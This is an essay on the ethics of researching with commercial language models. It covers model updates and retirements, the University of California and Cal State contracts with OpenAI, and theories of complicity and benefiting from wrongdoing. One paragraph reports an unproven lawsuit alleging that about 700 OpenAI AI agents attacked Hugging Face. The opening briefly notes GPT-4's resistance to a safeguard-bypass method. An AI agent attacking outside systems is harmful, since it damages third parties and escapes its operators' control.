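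Safety is a better reason for changing a model than for hiding the change. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 answered 21 percent of a set of improper questions in March 2023 and only 5 percent in June. The June version also resisted a well-known method of getting around its safeguards much more often. A developer would be wrong to leave the weaker version in general use just to keep studies repeatable. Yet GPT-3.5 answered more of the improper questions in June than in March, so researchers can't assume that every update makes a model safer. A short public note of what changed and when would rarely help an attacker. Restrictions on testing are harder to justify on safety grounds, because a developer that bans good-faith testers loses their reports, while malicious users can open new accounts.

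Developers withhold weights and training data to protect commercial secrets. They also have some reason to withhold full probabilities, which can help a competitor train an imitation. But secrecy is a poor reason for not announcing updates, since a rival learns very little from the date a model changed.

### When an unrepeatable result harms others

If a computer scientist studies a closed model for her own interest and can't repeat the result a year later, she has mainly wasted her own time. This becomes an ethical problem when other people paid for the study, took part in it or will be treated based on its findings.

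Suppose that in 2025 and 2026 a publicly funded team tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could spot dangerous drug combinations in patients' records, and that it published a favourable result in early 2027. Anthropic retired Sonnet 4.5 in November 2026, so a hospital that reads the paper can't use it. Anthropic recommends Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement, but a hospital that switched to it would be relying on a model the study didn't test. Sonnet 5.5 may well be better on average, but it could still miss combinations that the old model caught, just as GPT-4 gave new wrong answers to medical questions in 2023.

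The patients whose records the team used also have a stake in whether the model stays available. The Common Rule requires review boards to weigh a study's risks against its benefits, including the importance of the knowledge it is likely to produce. A result that applies only to a model nobody can use is less valuable and may not justify the same risk to patients' privacy.

Anthropic would share little of the blame if it gave the notice it promised. The team chose the model and could have read the retirement policy before applying for the grant. Anthropic's terms also disclaim any guarantee of accuracy, reliability or availability, according to CyberScoop, so the team would have little basis for a claim against it. A developer is more responsible when it changes a model without telling anyone, because the researchers could not have known about the change in advance.

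The team could have used Claude while keeping a set of patient records with known answers, budgeting to run every replacement model on them, and testing an open-weight model alongside. The hospital could then have adopted the newer Claude based on evidence about that model. If the newer model made fewer mistakes on the same records, insisting on the retired one only because the team had studied it would be no better for patients.

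## OpenAI's contracts with California's public universities

Many researchers now get a language model from their employer, unlike the team in the hospital example, which chose Claude on its own. On 19 November 2026 the University of California (UC) announced a deal with OpenAI that gives students and employees on its ten campuses free access to ChatGPT for a year. The state's other large public system, California State University (CSU), has had a contract with OpenAI since January 2025. Professors and students have objected to both agreements.

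### The University of California's one-year deal

The University of California (UC) will pay OpenAI $1.2 million for the year from 1 December 2026, according to a *Los Angeles Times* report cited in the Daily Bruin's *UC signs deal with OpenAI to expand AI access, lower costs* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *University of California Gives 300,000 Students Free ChatGPT and Codex* that more than 300,000 students and 265,000 faculty and staff can use ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version for universities, and the coding tool Codex, for which OpenAI has waived a monthly fee of $10 per user. The price includes only the basic models. Anyone who wants the more advanced ones must buy credits, which are discounted by 20 percent. The deal excludes UC's hospitals and clinics, and UC can still use other suppliers.

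Van Williams, UC's chief information officer, says that OpenAI will not use UC users' data to improve its technology and that UC can take legal action if OpenAI causes harm. *캘리포니아대 교수진, 12월 발효 앞둔 오픈AI 챗GPT 계약에 “현명하지 않다” 반발* (송, 2026), a Korean account of the American coverage, reports both terms. OpenAI already leaves Edu accounts out of training by default, so the main privacy gain is that fewer people will need personal accounts. UC ranks its data from P1, the least sensitive, to P4, and its head office still requires staff to get permission before they use ChatGPT Edu with P4 data, according to a UCOP newsletter (2026).

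UC's faculty share in running the university through the Academic Senate. The Senate's executive council learned of the planned purchase on 21 October, and on 30 October it asked UC's president, James Milliken, for a delay because it was worried about privacy, intellectual property and student learning. Its chair, Susannah Scott, called it "unwise" to give every student a tool that can do the work their degrees require before the university had dealt with those concerns. She argued that universal access would look like approval of AI in every course, and would "sit in tension" with the wishes of professors who restrict it. The council did not oppose AI, or access for researchers. In a second letter, on 20 November, Scott wrote that the Senate had learned of the final decision one hour before the public did.

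Milliken replied that the purchase neither requires anyone to use ChatGPT nor sets academic policy, and that all the campus heads support it. Williams had told Scott in October that the negotiations were a chance to cut costs, strengthen protections and include staff who could not buy licences themselves. UC also says that it had discussed the partnership with Senate leaders since the spring, but even if it did, that is not the same as asking for views on a contract. 송 reports that the president's office had promised in September to consult the Senate before signing. The administration also had an obvious group to ask, a Senate working group on AI that had delivered its final report in December 2025 (Palazoglu and Steintrager, 2026).

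Scott's worry about learning is reasonable, but the purchase may change less than she fears. In a Gallup survey in April, 57 percent of American college students said they used AI for coursework at least once a week. Research on whether this harms learning is mixed. In one Harvard study, physics students learned more from a purpose-built AI tutor than in class, but that result may not apply to a general chatbot that will write the whole essay.

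On 16 November, three days before the announcement, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He alleges that the company endangered the public by failing to secure its models, after about 700 of its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July. No court has yet tested the claim, and it does not concern ChatGPT Edu. But it is relevant to Codex, which can run commands on a researcher's own computer, so UC had good reason to ask OpenAI how it controls its agents before offering Codex to half a million people.

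### California State University's contracts and the price per person

CSU signed its first contract on 17 January 2025 without competitive bidding. *A dirty secret in disguise*, an opinion piece by DeHoyos in Chico State's student newspaper, gives the terms. CSU paid $16.92 million for 40,000 users from January to June 2025 and 500,000 users for the following year. OpenAI may not train on CSU's data, and CSU owns whatever ChatGPT produces for its users.

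In May 2026, California State University (CSU) confirmed that it had renewed its OpenAI contract for three years at $13 million a year, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California State University renews controversial system-wide contract with OpenAI* (2026). The Los Angeles newsroom LAist reported that the new contract allows 675,000 users and that CSU can cancel it each year with notice.

| Contract | Total price | Users allowed | Price per user per year |
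|---|---|---|---|
| UC, December 2026 to December 2027 | $1.2 million | about 565,000 | $2.12 |
| CSU, January 2025 to June 2026 | $16.92 million | 40,000, then 500,000 | about $32.50 |
| CSU, three-year renewal | $39 million | 675,000 | $19.26 |

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Plus in 2023 at $20 a month, or $240 a year, which is more than 110 times UC's price per person and about 12 times CSU's. This comparison overstates UC's discount, because Plus subscribers get some use of advanced models without buying credits. A closer comparison is the licence that UC Davis departments bought for their own staff, which cost $144 a year and included weekly credits for advanced models, according to UC Davis' *New ChatGPT Edu Agreement Offers Expanded Features, Lower Cost, New Terms*. That price is 68 times what UC now pays per person.

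These figures are the price divided by the number of people allowed to use ChatGPT, not the number who use it. If only 57 percent of those allowed used it, UC would be paying $3.73 per user and CSU nearly $34.

CSU pays about nine times as much per user as UC. Competition may explain part of the gap, since UC's administration told its governing board in September that it was considering either OpenAI or Anthropic. UC's price may also be low partly because it doesn't cover all use. A chemist who needs an advanced model to analyse spectra, for example, will have to buy credits, so UC's total spending with OpenAI will exceed $1.2 million.

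### The protests at California State University

Opponents of the CSU contract held a systemwide protest on 23 April 2026, before the renewal. On 20 October, students at San Diego State demonstrated to have the contract cancelled (Hyson 2026, *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI*).

Much of the anger is about money. Martha Lincoln, a professor at San Francisco State, told Tech Policy Press that it was a strange time to spend $16.9 million on a version of a free chatbot, when CSU was closing programmes and laying off staff. CSU faced a $144 million budget cut that year. Cancelling the renewal, which costs $13 million a year, would not close that gap, but the money would pay about 100 lecturers if each cost $130,000 in salary and benefits. According to a petition published by Action Network, Sonoma State laid off 46 faculty members in January 2025.

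The petition also objects that ChatGPT Edu does not rely on peer-reviewed sources, worsens teaching and working conditions, and endangers students' mental health. The objection about sources is partly right, because ChatGPT can look up peer-reviewed papers but doesn't limit its answers to them. Local News Matters (2026) quotes a professor who worries about CSU's own legal risk, given lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT use led to suicide or psychological harm. The allegations are unproven, but CSU has reason to follow the lawsuits because it provides ChatGPT to hundreds of thousands of young people.

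Others complain that CSU did not ask them. Piedmont Exedra's *Cal State struck a deal with OpenAI* reports that Katie Karroum, a student representative from the Northridge campus, was shocked by the announcement. DeHoyos objects that employees of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic sit on a CSU board that identifies the AI skills Californian workers need. Having rivals on the board limits OpenAI's influence, but all four companies gain if the board concludes that every student needs AI training.

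### Can a low price create dependence?

A cheap first contract can make it hard to refuse a more expensive one later. Suppose a biology lab at UC starts using Codex because it is free. Over the year, its members write their analysis scripts with it, build a custom assistant that knows the lab's protocols, check its output against hand-labelled data, and teach new students to work this way. If OpenAI raises the price in December 2027, the lab must either pay or rebuild the assistant and repeat the checks with another company's model. The university would face the same choice for 565,000 people used to the service. At CSU's current price per user, UC's bill would rise from $1.2 million to about $10.9 million.

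UC's head office already encourages departments to build custom assistants and lets staff connect ChatGPT to their email and calendars. OpenAI provides the training materials and will also help campus career centres teach students to use AI in job applications.

Google offers a precedent. It gave universities unlimited free storage for years, then announced in 2021 that each institution would get 100 terabytes for all its users to share. Universities storing more than that had to delete files, move them or pay.

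So far, however, OpenAI's prices for Californian universities have fallen at renewal. CSU's price per user dropped by about 40 percent, though part of that came from adding users. UC Davis also got a 40 percent cut, from $240 to $144, but its new contract introduced limits, including five Deep Research queries a day before a user has to spend credits. So a supplier can lower its price at renewal while making the service less useful to researchers. Deep discounts are also normal in education and do not prove a plan to trap customers. CSU's three-year licence for one Adobe service costs $8 per user per year, based on figures in The Orion, the Chico State newspaper.

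Developers cut prices while competing hard for users, so the cuts are weak evidence of what they would charge with fewer rivals. Universities do have some protection, since UC can leave its contract after a year and its campuses also use Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. UC and California's community colleges are discussing whether to expand their own AI systems to save money and protect data, according to LAist's *Why California's universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026). But an in-house system doesn't always replace a commercial one. UCSF, a medical campus, announced that it would add ChatGPT Enterprise even though it had already built a secure platform called Versa (UCSF, 2025).

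UC has also refused a supplier that its researchers relied on before. In 2019 it cancelled its subscriptions with Elsevier, the largest academic publisher, and it returned two years later under an agreement that made its researchers' articles free to read. Leaving OpenAI should be easier, because several developers sell models that can do most of the same work, while no other publisher sells Elsevier's articles. Switching is probably riskier for individual projects than for the university. A lab can reduce that risk by keeping its prompts and protocols in ordinary files and testing a second model while ChatGPT is still free.

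### Free access for people who could not pay

Supporters of both contracts appeal to fairness. UC's student regent, a graduate student at Davis, said that some students have long paid for premium models while others used free ones. Two Chico State professors, Nik Janos and Zach Justus, argued that students' and staff's data would also be less secure without ChatGPT Edu. The fairness argument applies to researchers too. UC Davis required licences to be charged to a department account, which a doctoral student in history with no grant could seldom do but a student in a well-funded laboratory could.

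UC's deal closes only part of this gap, because the history student gets the basic models while the laboratory can buy credits for better ones. A small allowance of credits for people without grants would do more for fairness than another discount. The argument also supports free access to any good model, not just OpenAI's. If UC ran an open-weight model for everyone, the history student would get the same help without UC paying a developer. But UC would have to pay for the computers and staff, and it would struggle to match OpenAI's price of $2.12 a person.

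### Contract terms that faculty unions propose

In April 2026 the faculty union at Rutgers University in New Jersey proposed adding an article on technology to its employment contract. Paris (2026), in *Meeting the Moment*, explains that the union surveyed its members and then asked for a say in decisions about technology, freedom from surveillance, openness about how the tools work, and accountability from the university. It did not want to stop individuals from using Copilot on their email or researchers from running small models locally, and it opposed efforts to catch and punish students who use AI. In June the union was still waiting for management's response. Unions at the City University of New York and the University of Michigan have already won some protection from AI and some oversight of it.

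A right to take part in decisions would have met the UC Senate's main complaint, as long as it applied before signing. Professors at the University of Colorado, who had no such right, used public records requests to obtain the terms of technology contracts and petitioned against an OpenAI deal the university had already made. The university then delayed student access from March until at least 14 August at the request of its Faculty Council, according to Axios' *CU delays ChatGPT access for students* (2026).

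The terms on surveillance and accountability also matter when a university builds its own tools. Professors at Arizona State reported that a university AI application had used their recorded lectures without their consent, and that students were charged for access to the resulting material.

The Rutgers terms protect people who work at the university. They would not help the labellers in Nairobi or the writers whose books Anthropic pirated, unless the union used its say in purchasing to ask about them. A clause could require the university to publish, before it buys a model, what the developer discloses about its data workers' pay and the sources of its training data. If the developer disclosed almost nothing, the university would have to explain publicly why it was buying the model anyway.

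### How far a researcher answers for her employer's supplier

The ecologist who paid $35 to have Claude sort her abstracts chose the supplier herself. A UC researcher who used ChatGPT Edu for the same job would neither choose OpenAI nor pay it. UC pays the same fee whether or not she uses the service, so her use brings OpenAI no extra money unless she buys credits. It may slightly strengthen the case for renewal, since administrators can cite heavy use as a sign of demand. Her responsibility for the purchase is still tiny compared with that of Milliken and the officials who negotiated it.

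Milliken defended the deal by saying that nobody has to use ChatGPT. If that is true, the researcher is still responsible for deciding to use it in her study. She also has to check the labels, protect any participants and report which model she used. By using the service, she accepts conditions that UC passes on to each user, which UC Davis' *UC Terms of Use for OpenAI Services* sets out. UC's approval means that its lawyers and security staff found the terms acceptable, but it doesn't show how OpenAI's suppliers treat their workers.

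Some employees have much less choice. An administrator can't easily avoid ChatGPT if her office has built its routine around a ChatGPT assistant, and neither can a postdoctoral researcher avoid Codex if his supervisor has organised the lab's work around it. ChatGPT may even search and summarise the emails of a professor who never uses it, if a colleague she writes to has connected his Outlook account. Holding these people responsible for OpenAI's conduct would be unfair. They can reasonably ask for another way to do the work, and the person who set up the routine should provide one.

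UC has bargaining power that individual researchers lack. OpenAI agreed to terms on data and legal action, which suggests that it will negotiate with a customer of this size. UC could have asked which firms label data for OpenAI and what they pay, or requested a year's notice before OpenAI withdraws a model that researchers rely on. In October the Senate listed concerns about privacy, intellectual property and learning, but not about how OpenAI treats its data workers. Professors who sit on the Senate's committees therefore bear more responsibility than a doctoral student who only uses the product, and they have until December 2027 to raise these issues with Milliken.

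## Whether a company's wrongs make research with its products wrong

Many researchers can choose whether to use commercial language models, and some avoid them for moral reasons. In *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025), 45 of 210 scientists who program raised ethical concerns in their written answers. Many worried about the environment, but one objected to the companies' "highly immoral practices" and another called training "basically theft". DataEthics.eu's *We Are All Complicit In Digital Theft of Copyright* extends the charge of theft to everyone who uses ChatGPT or Gemini, but concedes that blaming users is in many ways unfair.

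The argument behind these complaints has several steps:

1. The developer did a serious wrong and has not put it right.
2. A researcher who uses the developer's product contributes to that wrong or knowingly benefits from it.
3. Nobody should do either without a strong enough reason.
4. This study does not provide one.
5. So the study is ethically worse for using the product.

The conclusion is modest, because a study can be worse in one respect and still be well worth doing.

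### Has the developer done a wrong that it has not repaired?

The law doesn't settle what counts as a wrong. Judge Alsup held that training on purchased books is fair use, but a critic can accept his reading of the law and still object. *AI Art is Theft* (Goetze, 2024) concludes that AI image generators involve an unethical kind of labour theft, and that many other AI products do too if the argument is right. *A Canary in the AI Coal Mine* (Precel, McDonald and colleagues, 2024) points out that courts and governments have often approved takings of property that people now condemn. One of its examples is the enclosure of English farmland, which landowners justified partly by better farming methods. The poor lost land that their families had farmed for generations, although the gains from those methods could have been shared with them.

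The computer scientist William Bowman takes the opposite view in *Against Vibes Part 2* (2026). He argues that copying can be illegal without harming anyone, and that copyright does harm by giving authors a monopoly lasting 70 years after their death. This is persuasive for a novelist who died in 1960, but much less so for a living one who may lose sales to machine-written novels, the harm that Judge Chhabria expected in the Meta case.

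Low pay and poor care for people who read descriptions of child abuse are easier to condemn. But Sama set the wages, so OpenAI's share of the blame depends on what it could have known and changed. Hedfeld (2026), in *Language Models as a Challenge for Business Ethics*, argues that competition rewards speed and secrecy, and that developers' ethical failings are therefore not just failures of individual responsibility. Competition helps to explain why developers neglect such problems, but it is a poor excuse here, because doubling the labellers' take-home pay would have cost at most about $32,000, too little to put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

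A company can also repair a wrong by compensating the victims and changing what it does. Anthropic has done much of this for the pirated books on the settlement list. As far as the public record shows, OpenAI and Sama have paid the Nairobi labellers nothing beyond their wages.

### Does one customer make a difference?

A payment made today can't cause a wrong that is already over. Lepora and Goodin's 2017 précis of their book *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) defines complicity as a secondary contribution that at least potentially helps to cause the wrong, so pardoning a wrong that is wholly in the past does not qualify. If the ecologist who paid Anthropic $35 to sort her abstracts is complicit in anything, it must be in what the company and its suppliers are doing now or will do later.

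Many people doubt that she contributes even to that, since Anthropic would hire the same raters if she had never opened an account. De Fine Licht (2025) makes the same point about universities in *Rethinking the Ethics of GenAI in Higher Education*, arguing that developers would build their general-purpose models whether or not one university bought access. Bowman goes further and argues that the industry would keep its power even if everyone boycotted it, because investors and debt sustain it, not subscriptions. This is an exaggeration, because the investors who bought about $81 billion of Anthropic's shares in November were paying for the customers they expect it to have. But it is still hard to see how one customer could matter.

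*Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) offers the best-known reply. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time customers have bought 25. Most purchases change nothing. But a shopper who doesn't know how many chickens the butcher has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an order for 25 more. Her expected effect is therefore one chicken, the same as if the butcher ordered a new chicken for each one sold.

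Kagan addresses his argument to consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. If n purchases together do harm B and bring benefit g, each purchase has an expected harm of B/n and a benefit of g/n. When B is greater than g, each purchase is expected to do more harm than good, and a consequentialist should condemn it.

An example with invented figures shows how the reasoning might apply to a language model. For every 100,000 new subscribers, a developer orders another 1,000 hours of labelling from a firm that underpays its workers by $5 an hour. Each order costs the workers $5,000. A researcher who subscribes has a 1 in 100,000 chance of triggering an order, so on average she adds 36 seconds of labelling and five cents of lost wages.

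Five cents in lost wages still matters, and reading violent text all day harms workers in other ways too. But a subscription that saves a researcher a week of work probably does far more good than harm. Kagan assumed that a chicken suffers more than the shopper enjoys eating it, and nobody can assume that the harm outweighs the benefit here. A consequentialist would object mainly if the researcher could get the same help from a developer whose suppliers paid fairly.

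Kagan also admits that the argument fails for a shopper who knows that her purchase won't trigger an order. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that real customers often come close to knowing this. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. Richard would print 25,000 the next month only if he sold more than 18,000. One extra sale could in principle push him past 18,000, but a customer who knows his sales figures can be almost certain that hers won't. Budolfson thinks real supply chains contain similar buffers, such as the meat that shops reliably fail to sell.

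Suppose the developer has 1.03 million subscribers, give or take a few thousand, and will order more labelling only when it reaches 1.1 million. The researcher's chance of triggering an order might then be 1 in 10 million, which would cut her expected effect from 5 cents to 0.05 cents.

Budolfson's argument is in one way stronger for labelling than for chicken, because a shop has to replace each chicken it sells, while a developer can use the same labelled examples for any number of customers. The developer probably decides how much labelling to buy based on its models' weaknesses and its rivals' progress, not its number of subscribers.

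Budolfson also argues that a shopper who can't affect how many chickens a farm raises can't be expected to add to its revenue either, so she doesn't support the farm in the way that a charge of complicity requires. This argument fits language models less well. The shopper buys through a supermarket and several wholesalers, but the ecologist pays Anthropic directly, and it receives her $35 even if the payment has no effect on the raters.

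A group can't rely on the same excuse so easily. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) argues that if buffers make it pointless for individuals to change their behaviour, they give the group just as much reason not to change, so the verdicts on the individual and the group don't conflict. A thousand ecologists who stopped using Anthropic's products would probably achieve little more than one. A university system with half a million users, or a coalition of such systems, might be large enough to get a response. De Fine Licht accepts this, because developers value universities as customers and recruit their graduates, and concludes that universities plausibly have a duty to work together against exploitation.

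Researchers can also influence other people's choices, an effect that Kagan mentions but sets aside. Bowman thinks that uncritical use of models and uncritical reporting on them strengthen the industry more than paying for a subscription does. A widely read methods paper that recommends Claude may lead thousands of people to use it, so its author may contribute far more to Anthropic than the price of her own account.

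### Is taking part enough?

In the book *Complicity*, the philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that people who intentionally take part in a wrong are accountable for it "independently of the actual difference" they make (his central principle, quoted in Pauer-Studer's *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*). Kutz bases this accountability on each person's intention to do their part in something the group does. If one friend brings the wine and another the cheese, both can say "we had a picnic", and the same holds when a group does something wrong.

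Kutz gives the example of an engineer who designs control modules for a company and has reason to think that some of them go into land mines. Another example is Miriam, who has pacifist leanings but works in a university laboratory on technology that the Defense Department funds and will probably use in weapons. In Kutz's view, neither can escape responsibility by saying that they only did their own small job.

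The ecologist's case differs because she doesn't share a goal with the firms that hire raters, since she would be just as happy if the raters earned twice as much. She also bought only one batch of labels, while the engineer works for his company every day. Kutz's principle applies more naturally to researchers who work with a developer, such as a computer scientist whom OpenAI pays to test its models.

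Pauer-Studer doubts that intentions can matter so much, because people who fear blame describe their intentions favourably and sometimes believe what they say. She asks instead whether a person's account of their professional role is coherent, given the practices they take part in. She is writing about members of organisations, but the question might make some customers uncomfortable too. A labour sociologist who campaigns for fair pay in platform work, and then codes her interviews with a model without asking who trained it, would struggle to give a coherent account of her role.

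Mellema (2016), in *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, distinguishes accomplices, who must do something that contributes to the wrong, from people who are only tainted by it. The ecologist may feel tainted without being much of an accomplice.

Complicity also comes in degrees. Reagle, in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, sets out the formula that Lepora and Goodin use:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

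Responsibility depends on whether people acted freely and knew about the wrong and their part in it. Contribution depends on factors such as how essential their help was, how close it was to the wrong in the chain of causes, and whether they could undo it. Shared purpose is how far they wanted what the wrongdoer wanted.

Nobody can measure responsibility, badness or contribution, but invented scores between 0 and 1 show how the formula works. Suppose a manager at a developer signs a labelling contract without checking the working conditions, and scores 0.8 for responsibility, 0.6 for badness and 0.5 for contribution. With no shared purpose, the manager's blame is 0.24. A customer who knows about the conditions might have the same responsibility for the same wrong but a contribution of only 0.0001. Her blame is 0.000048, one five-thousandth of the manager's.

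An administrator whose employer gives her no choice but to use ChatGPT has no responsibility for using it, so she is not to blame. Sharing a company's wrongful purpose, however, can make someone blameworthy. A computer scientist who picks a labelling platform because he wants workers who can't afford to refuse low pay deserves blame even if his order is too small to affect anyone's wages.

### Benefiting from someone else's wrong

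A customer who contributes almost nothing to a company's wrongs may still benefit from them. Philosophers have discussed this mainly when writing about slavery, colonialism and discrimination, and disagree about what beneficiaries owe.

In 1975 Robert Fullinwider imagined a man who goes on holiday while his neighbour is having a driveway paved. An enemy of the neighbour swaps the instructions, so the builders pave the holidaymaker's driveway at the neighbour's expense. The neighbour has a claim against the enemy, but Fullinwider thought the holidaymaker owes nothing, because he never asked for the new driveway. He would be in a much worse position if he had accepted the benefit willingly.

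Daniel Butt argued in 2007 that even people who benefit unwillingly from an injustice can owe something. In his view, people who sincerely condemn an injustice should not be content to keep what they gained from it while the victims go without. Christian Barry and David Wiens later proposed a narrower rule, under which innocent beneficiaries have special duties only if keeping the benefit sustains the harm. For example, someone who unknowingly inherits a stolen painting prolongs the owner's loss by keeping it.

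A researcher who subscribes to ChatGPT after reading about Sama accepts the benefit willingly, so she can't use the holidaymaker's excuse. But she gains very little from the wrong itself. She benefits from the labelling, which would not have been wrong if the workers had received decent pay and proper care. The extra $32,000 would have come to about three-hundredths of a cent for each of 100 million users. If OpenAI had made sure that the workers got it, she would almost certainly have the same filter at the same price.

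Training on books without permission is a harder case. If every author could have refused or demanded a fee, developers might have had to charge more or sell worse models. Anyone who considers such training wrong should therefore accept that users gain from the wrong itself.

Neither Butt's view nor Barry and Wiens's narrower rule necessarily requires a researcher who benefits from a company's wrongs to stop using its product. On Butt's view, the natural response is to help the victims, for example by donating to an organisation such as Kenya's Data Labelers Association. Under Barry and Wiens's rule, the researcher would owe the labellers nothing for benefiting unless her use prolonged their harm, and it is hard to see how it could. An author who wants her book removed from a model could more plausibly argue that each use of the model continues the wrong.

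### Phones, clothes and journals

If using a product linked to wrongdoing always required a strong justification, researchers would need one for almost everything on their desks. De Fine Licht argues that the reasoning behind a ban on AI would also require universities to ban computers, since manufacturers get some of the materials through exploitative labour and environmental damage. No university could work without computers, so he thinks the reasoning must be faulty.

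Researchers also rely on phones and computers, and miners in the Congo, some of them children, have dug cobalt for phone batteries in dangerous conditions. This is a good objection to banning research with the products of companies that do wrong, but a weaker objection to requiring researchers to have a reason for using those products. Universities have an excellent reason to use computers, because they can't do research without them and every major manufacturer depends on similar mines. A fieldworker who needs a phone for safety has a strong reason to buy one, but not to replace it every year.

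Universities already accept some responsibility of this kind for clothing. Student protests over sweatshops led many American universities to adopt codes of conduct for the factories that make clothes with their logos. The Worker Rights Consortium, which students and universities set up in 2000, investigates conditions there. A university that cares about these workers' wages can reasonably ask how much the people who train its chatbot earn.

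Commercial journals are the most awkward comparison. Scholars write and review for them without pay, while Taylor & Francis makes an operating profit of more than a third of its revenue. Someone who boycotts ChatGPT for profiting from unpaid writers but reviews articles for Taylor & Francis seems inconsistent. However, reviewers know who profits and can refuse, while most people whose writing was used as training data could not. Academics have also objected to publishers. After protests by researchers and doctors, Reed Elsevier, the owner of the largest journal publisher, announced in 2007 that it would stop organising arms fairs.

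Inconsistency is therefore a reason to apply the standard more widely rather than drop it, but a single researcher can investigate only a few suppliers. *To Vibe Research or Not to Vibe Research?* (2026), a paper on AI in qualitative research, cites the view that it is not enough to make individual researchers responsible for resisting a market that a few companies control.

The more the user contributes to a wrong, the stronger the reason must be. Since the ecologist contributes so little, saving two weeks of reading may be reason enough, unless another model that raises fewer concerns would do the job equally well. A hospital team that can prevent dangerous drug combinations has a much better reason. Even so, Lepora and Goodin hold that a contribution to a wrong remains bad when it is the lesser evil, as when an aid agency has to supply a warlord to feed the hungry.

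### Nazi hypothermia data and the HeLa cells

Medical researchers have argued for decades about whether to use knowledge gained through wrongdoing. In 1942 and 1943 doctors at the Dachau concentration camp put about 300 prisoners in icy water to learn how to revive German airmen, and killed between 80 and 90 of them. In the 1980s Robert Pozos, who studied hypothermia at the University of Minnesota, wanted to analyse and republish the results because no decent scientist could repeat the experiments. Arnold Relman, the editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, refused to publish them. In 1990 the same journal published an analysis of the records by the surgeon Robert Berger, a Holocaust survivor, who found that the experiments were badly designed and the main report unreliable.

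The comparison with language models holds in two respects. Using results from a past wrong can't directly hurt the victims again, but it may suggest that the wrong was acceptable. People who mistreat their subjects or workers may also produce poor data. Some Outlier raters, for example, had too little time to judge answers properly.

The comparison fails badly in other respects. The crimes at Dachau were far worse, and the doctors could not have obtained the results without them, whereas developers can get labels from people they treat well. But someone who cites the Dachau results pays nothing to the men responsible, while the ecologist pays a company that still operates and still needs raters.

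HeLa cells are a closer match. In 1951 doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital took cells from Henrietta Lacks, a Black woman with cervical cancer, without her knowledge. The cells multiplied in the laboratory as no others had, and biologists around the world still use them. Companies sold them while her family received nothing. In 2013 the US National Institutes of Health gave members of the family a say in who may see the cells' genome data. In 2023 her estate settled with a biotechnology company it had accused of being "unjustly enriched". Precel and colleagues note that some critics make the same accusation against the companies that build language models.

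Doctors in 1951 commonly used patients' tissue without asking, so taking Henrietta Lacks's cells broke few rules of the time. Training AI models on web pages may likewise turn out to be lawful. Almost all the researchers who later used the cells had no part in taking them, and companies still make money selling them. The remedies gave her family money and some control but left laboratories free to use the cells. A similar settlement might give authors fees and a say in future uses of their work.

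Negotiation is much harder for language models because it would involve millions of authors rather than one family. The losses also differ, since the cells' genome reveals medical information about Lacks's relatives, while a model can take paid work away from authors, as Precel and colleagues stress. The burden may be uneven too, because they found that common training datasets contain about two to 6.5 times as much writing by Jewish Americans as that group's size would predict.

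### Unreliable, wrong or unfit to publish

The Dachau debate involved questions that people often confuse. Findings can be unreliable, a researcher can have acted wrongly, and a journal can have good reason to reject a study, but none of these implies the others.

The ecologist's labels would be just as accurate if the raters had earned $2 an hour. The pharmacologist's figure for how often Claude recommends a dangerous dose may not hold for the next version, even though neither she nor Anthropic has done anything wrong. The sociologist may have identified the right themes in the farm worker's interview, but she broke her promise to him by pasting it into ChatGPT.

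A journal needs a further reason to reject accurate work. It has one if publication would itself cause harm, for example by letting readers identify the farm worker. It might also want to discourage other researchers from doing the same thing. That is a serious argument when the researchers themselves mistreat people, but a weak one when the supplier is at fault. Rejecting a paper about beetles would deprive readers of the findings without harming Anthropic. A consistent journal would also have to reject studies that used almost any commercial model, since hardly any developer can show that all its raters were fairly paid.

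Refusing to cite the paper would be worse. A citation credits the ecologist, not Anthropic, and a colleague who used her findings without citing her would be plagiarising. Citation matters more when it credits the company itself. A mathematician who cites OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper for its method should also cite Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, who developed the approach.

### The eight cases compared

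The argument is much stronger in some of the eight cases than in others.

| Case | Evidence | Does the wrong continue? | Compensation so far | Does present use pay for it? | Who bears the harm? | Is there a substitute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan labellers (Sama and OpenAI) | Strong on pay, weaker on how common the psychological harm was | That project ended in 2022; little is known about current suppliers | None known | Not for that project, but perhaps for similar work | Data workers | Hard to find, because most developers hide their suppliers |
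| Outlier freelancers (Scale AI) | Good on unpaid waiting and tracking; no regulator has ruled | Yes | None known | Yes, if the developer buys from Scale AI | Data workers, including some academics | Hard to find, for the same reason |
| Pirated books (Anthropic) | Very strong on the piracy, from a court ruling | Piracy apparently not; training without consent does | About $3,000 per listed work, nothing for others | Not for piracy, but for training without consent | Authors and publishers | A few models trained on openly licensed text |
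| Sales of scholarly work (Informa, Wiley) | Strong that the sales happened; terms mostly secret | Yes | Some royalties, often small or none | Indirectly, through developers' licence fees | Scholars who had no say | Other publishers, for new work |
| ChatGPT logs (OpenAI) | Very strong, from court orders | Deletion has resumed for most users; OpenAI still holds some deleted chats | None known | Hardly | Users and the people they write about | Yes, a model on the researcher's own computer |
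| Navier–Stokes proof (OpenAI) | Weak on use of the drafts, good on missing citations | OpenAI corrected the citations; the conflict of interest remains | Credit, but only in part | No evidence that it does | Mathematicians with unpublished ideas | Yes, for many tasks |
| Changing and retired models | Strong | Yes | Some extended access | Yes | Researchers and people who rely on their results | Often, an open-weight model |
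| Contracts with UC and CSU (OpenAI) | Strong on price and lack of consultation; dependence is only a prediction | Yes | Not applicable | Yes, through the university | Staff and students who had no say | Yes, several rival services |

The argument is strongest for current data work like that organised by Outlier. Workers are losing pay, nobody appears to have compensated them, and developers buy the results with their customers' money. The harm in the Nairobi case was worse and is better documented, but that project is over, so it matters mainly as a warning about developers that don't check how their suppliers treat people.

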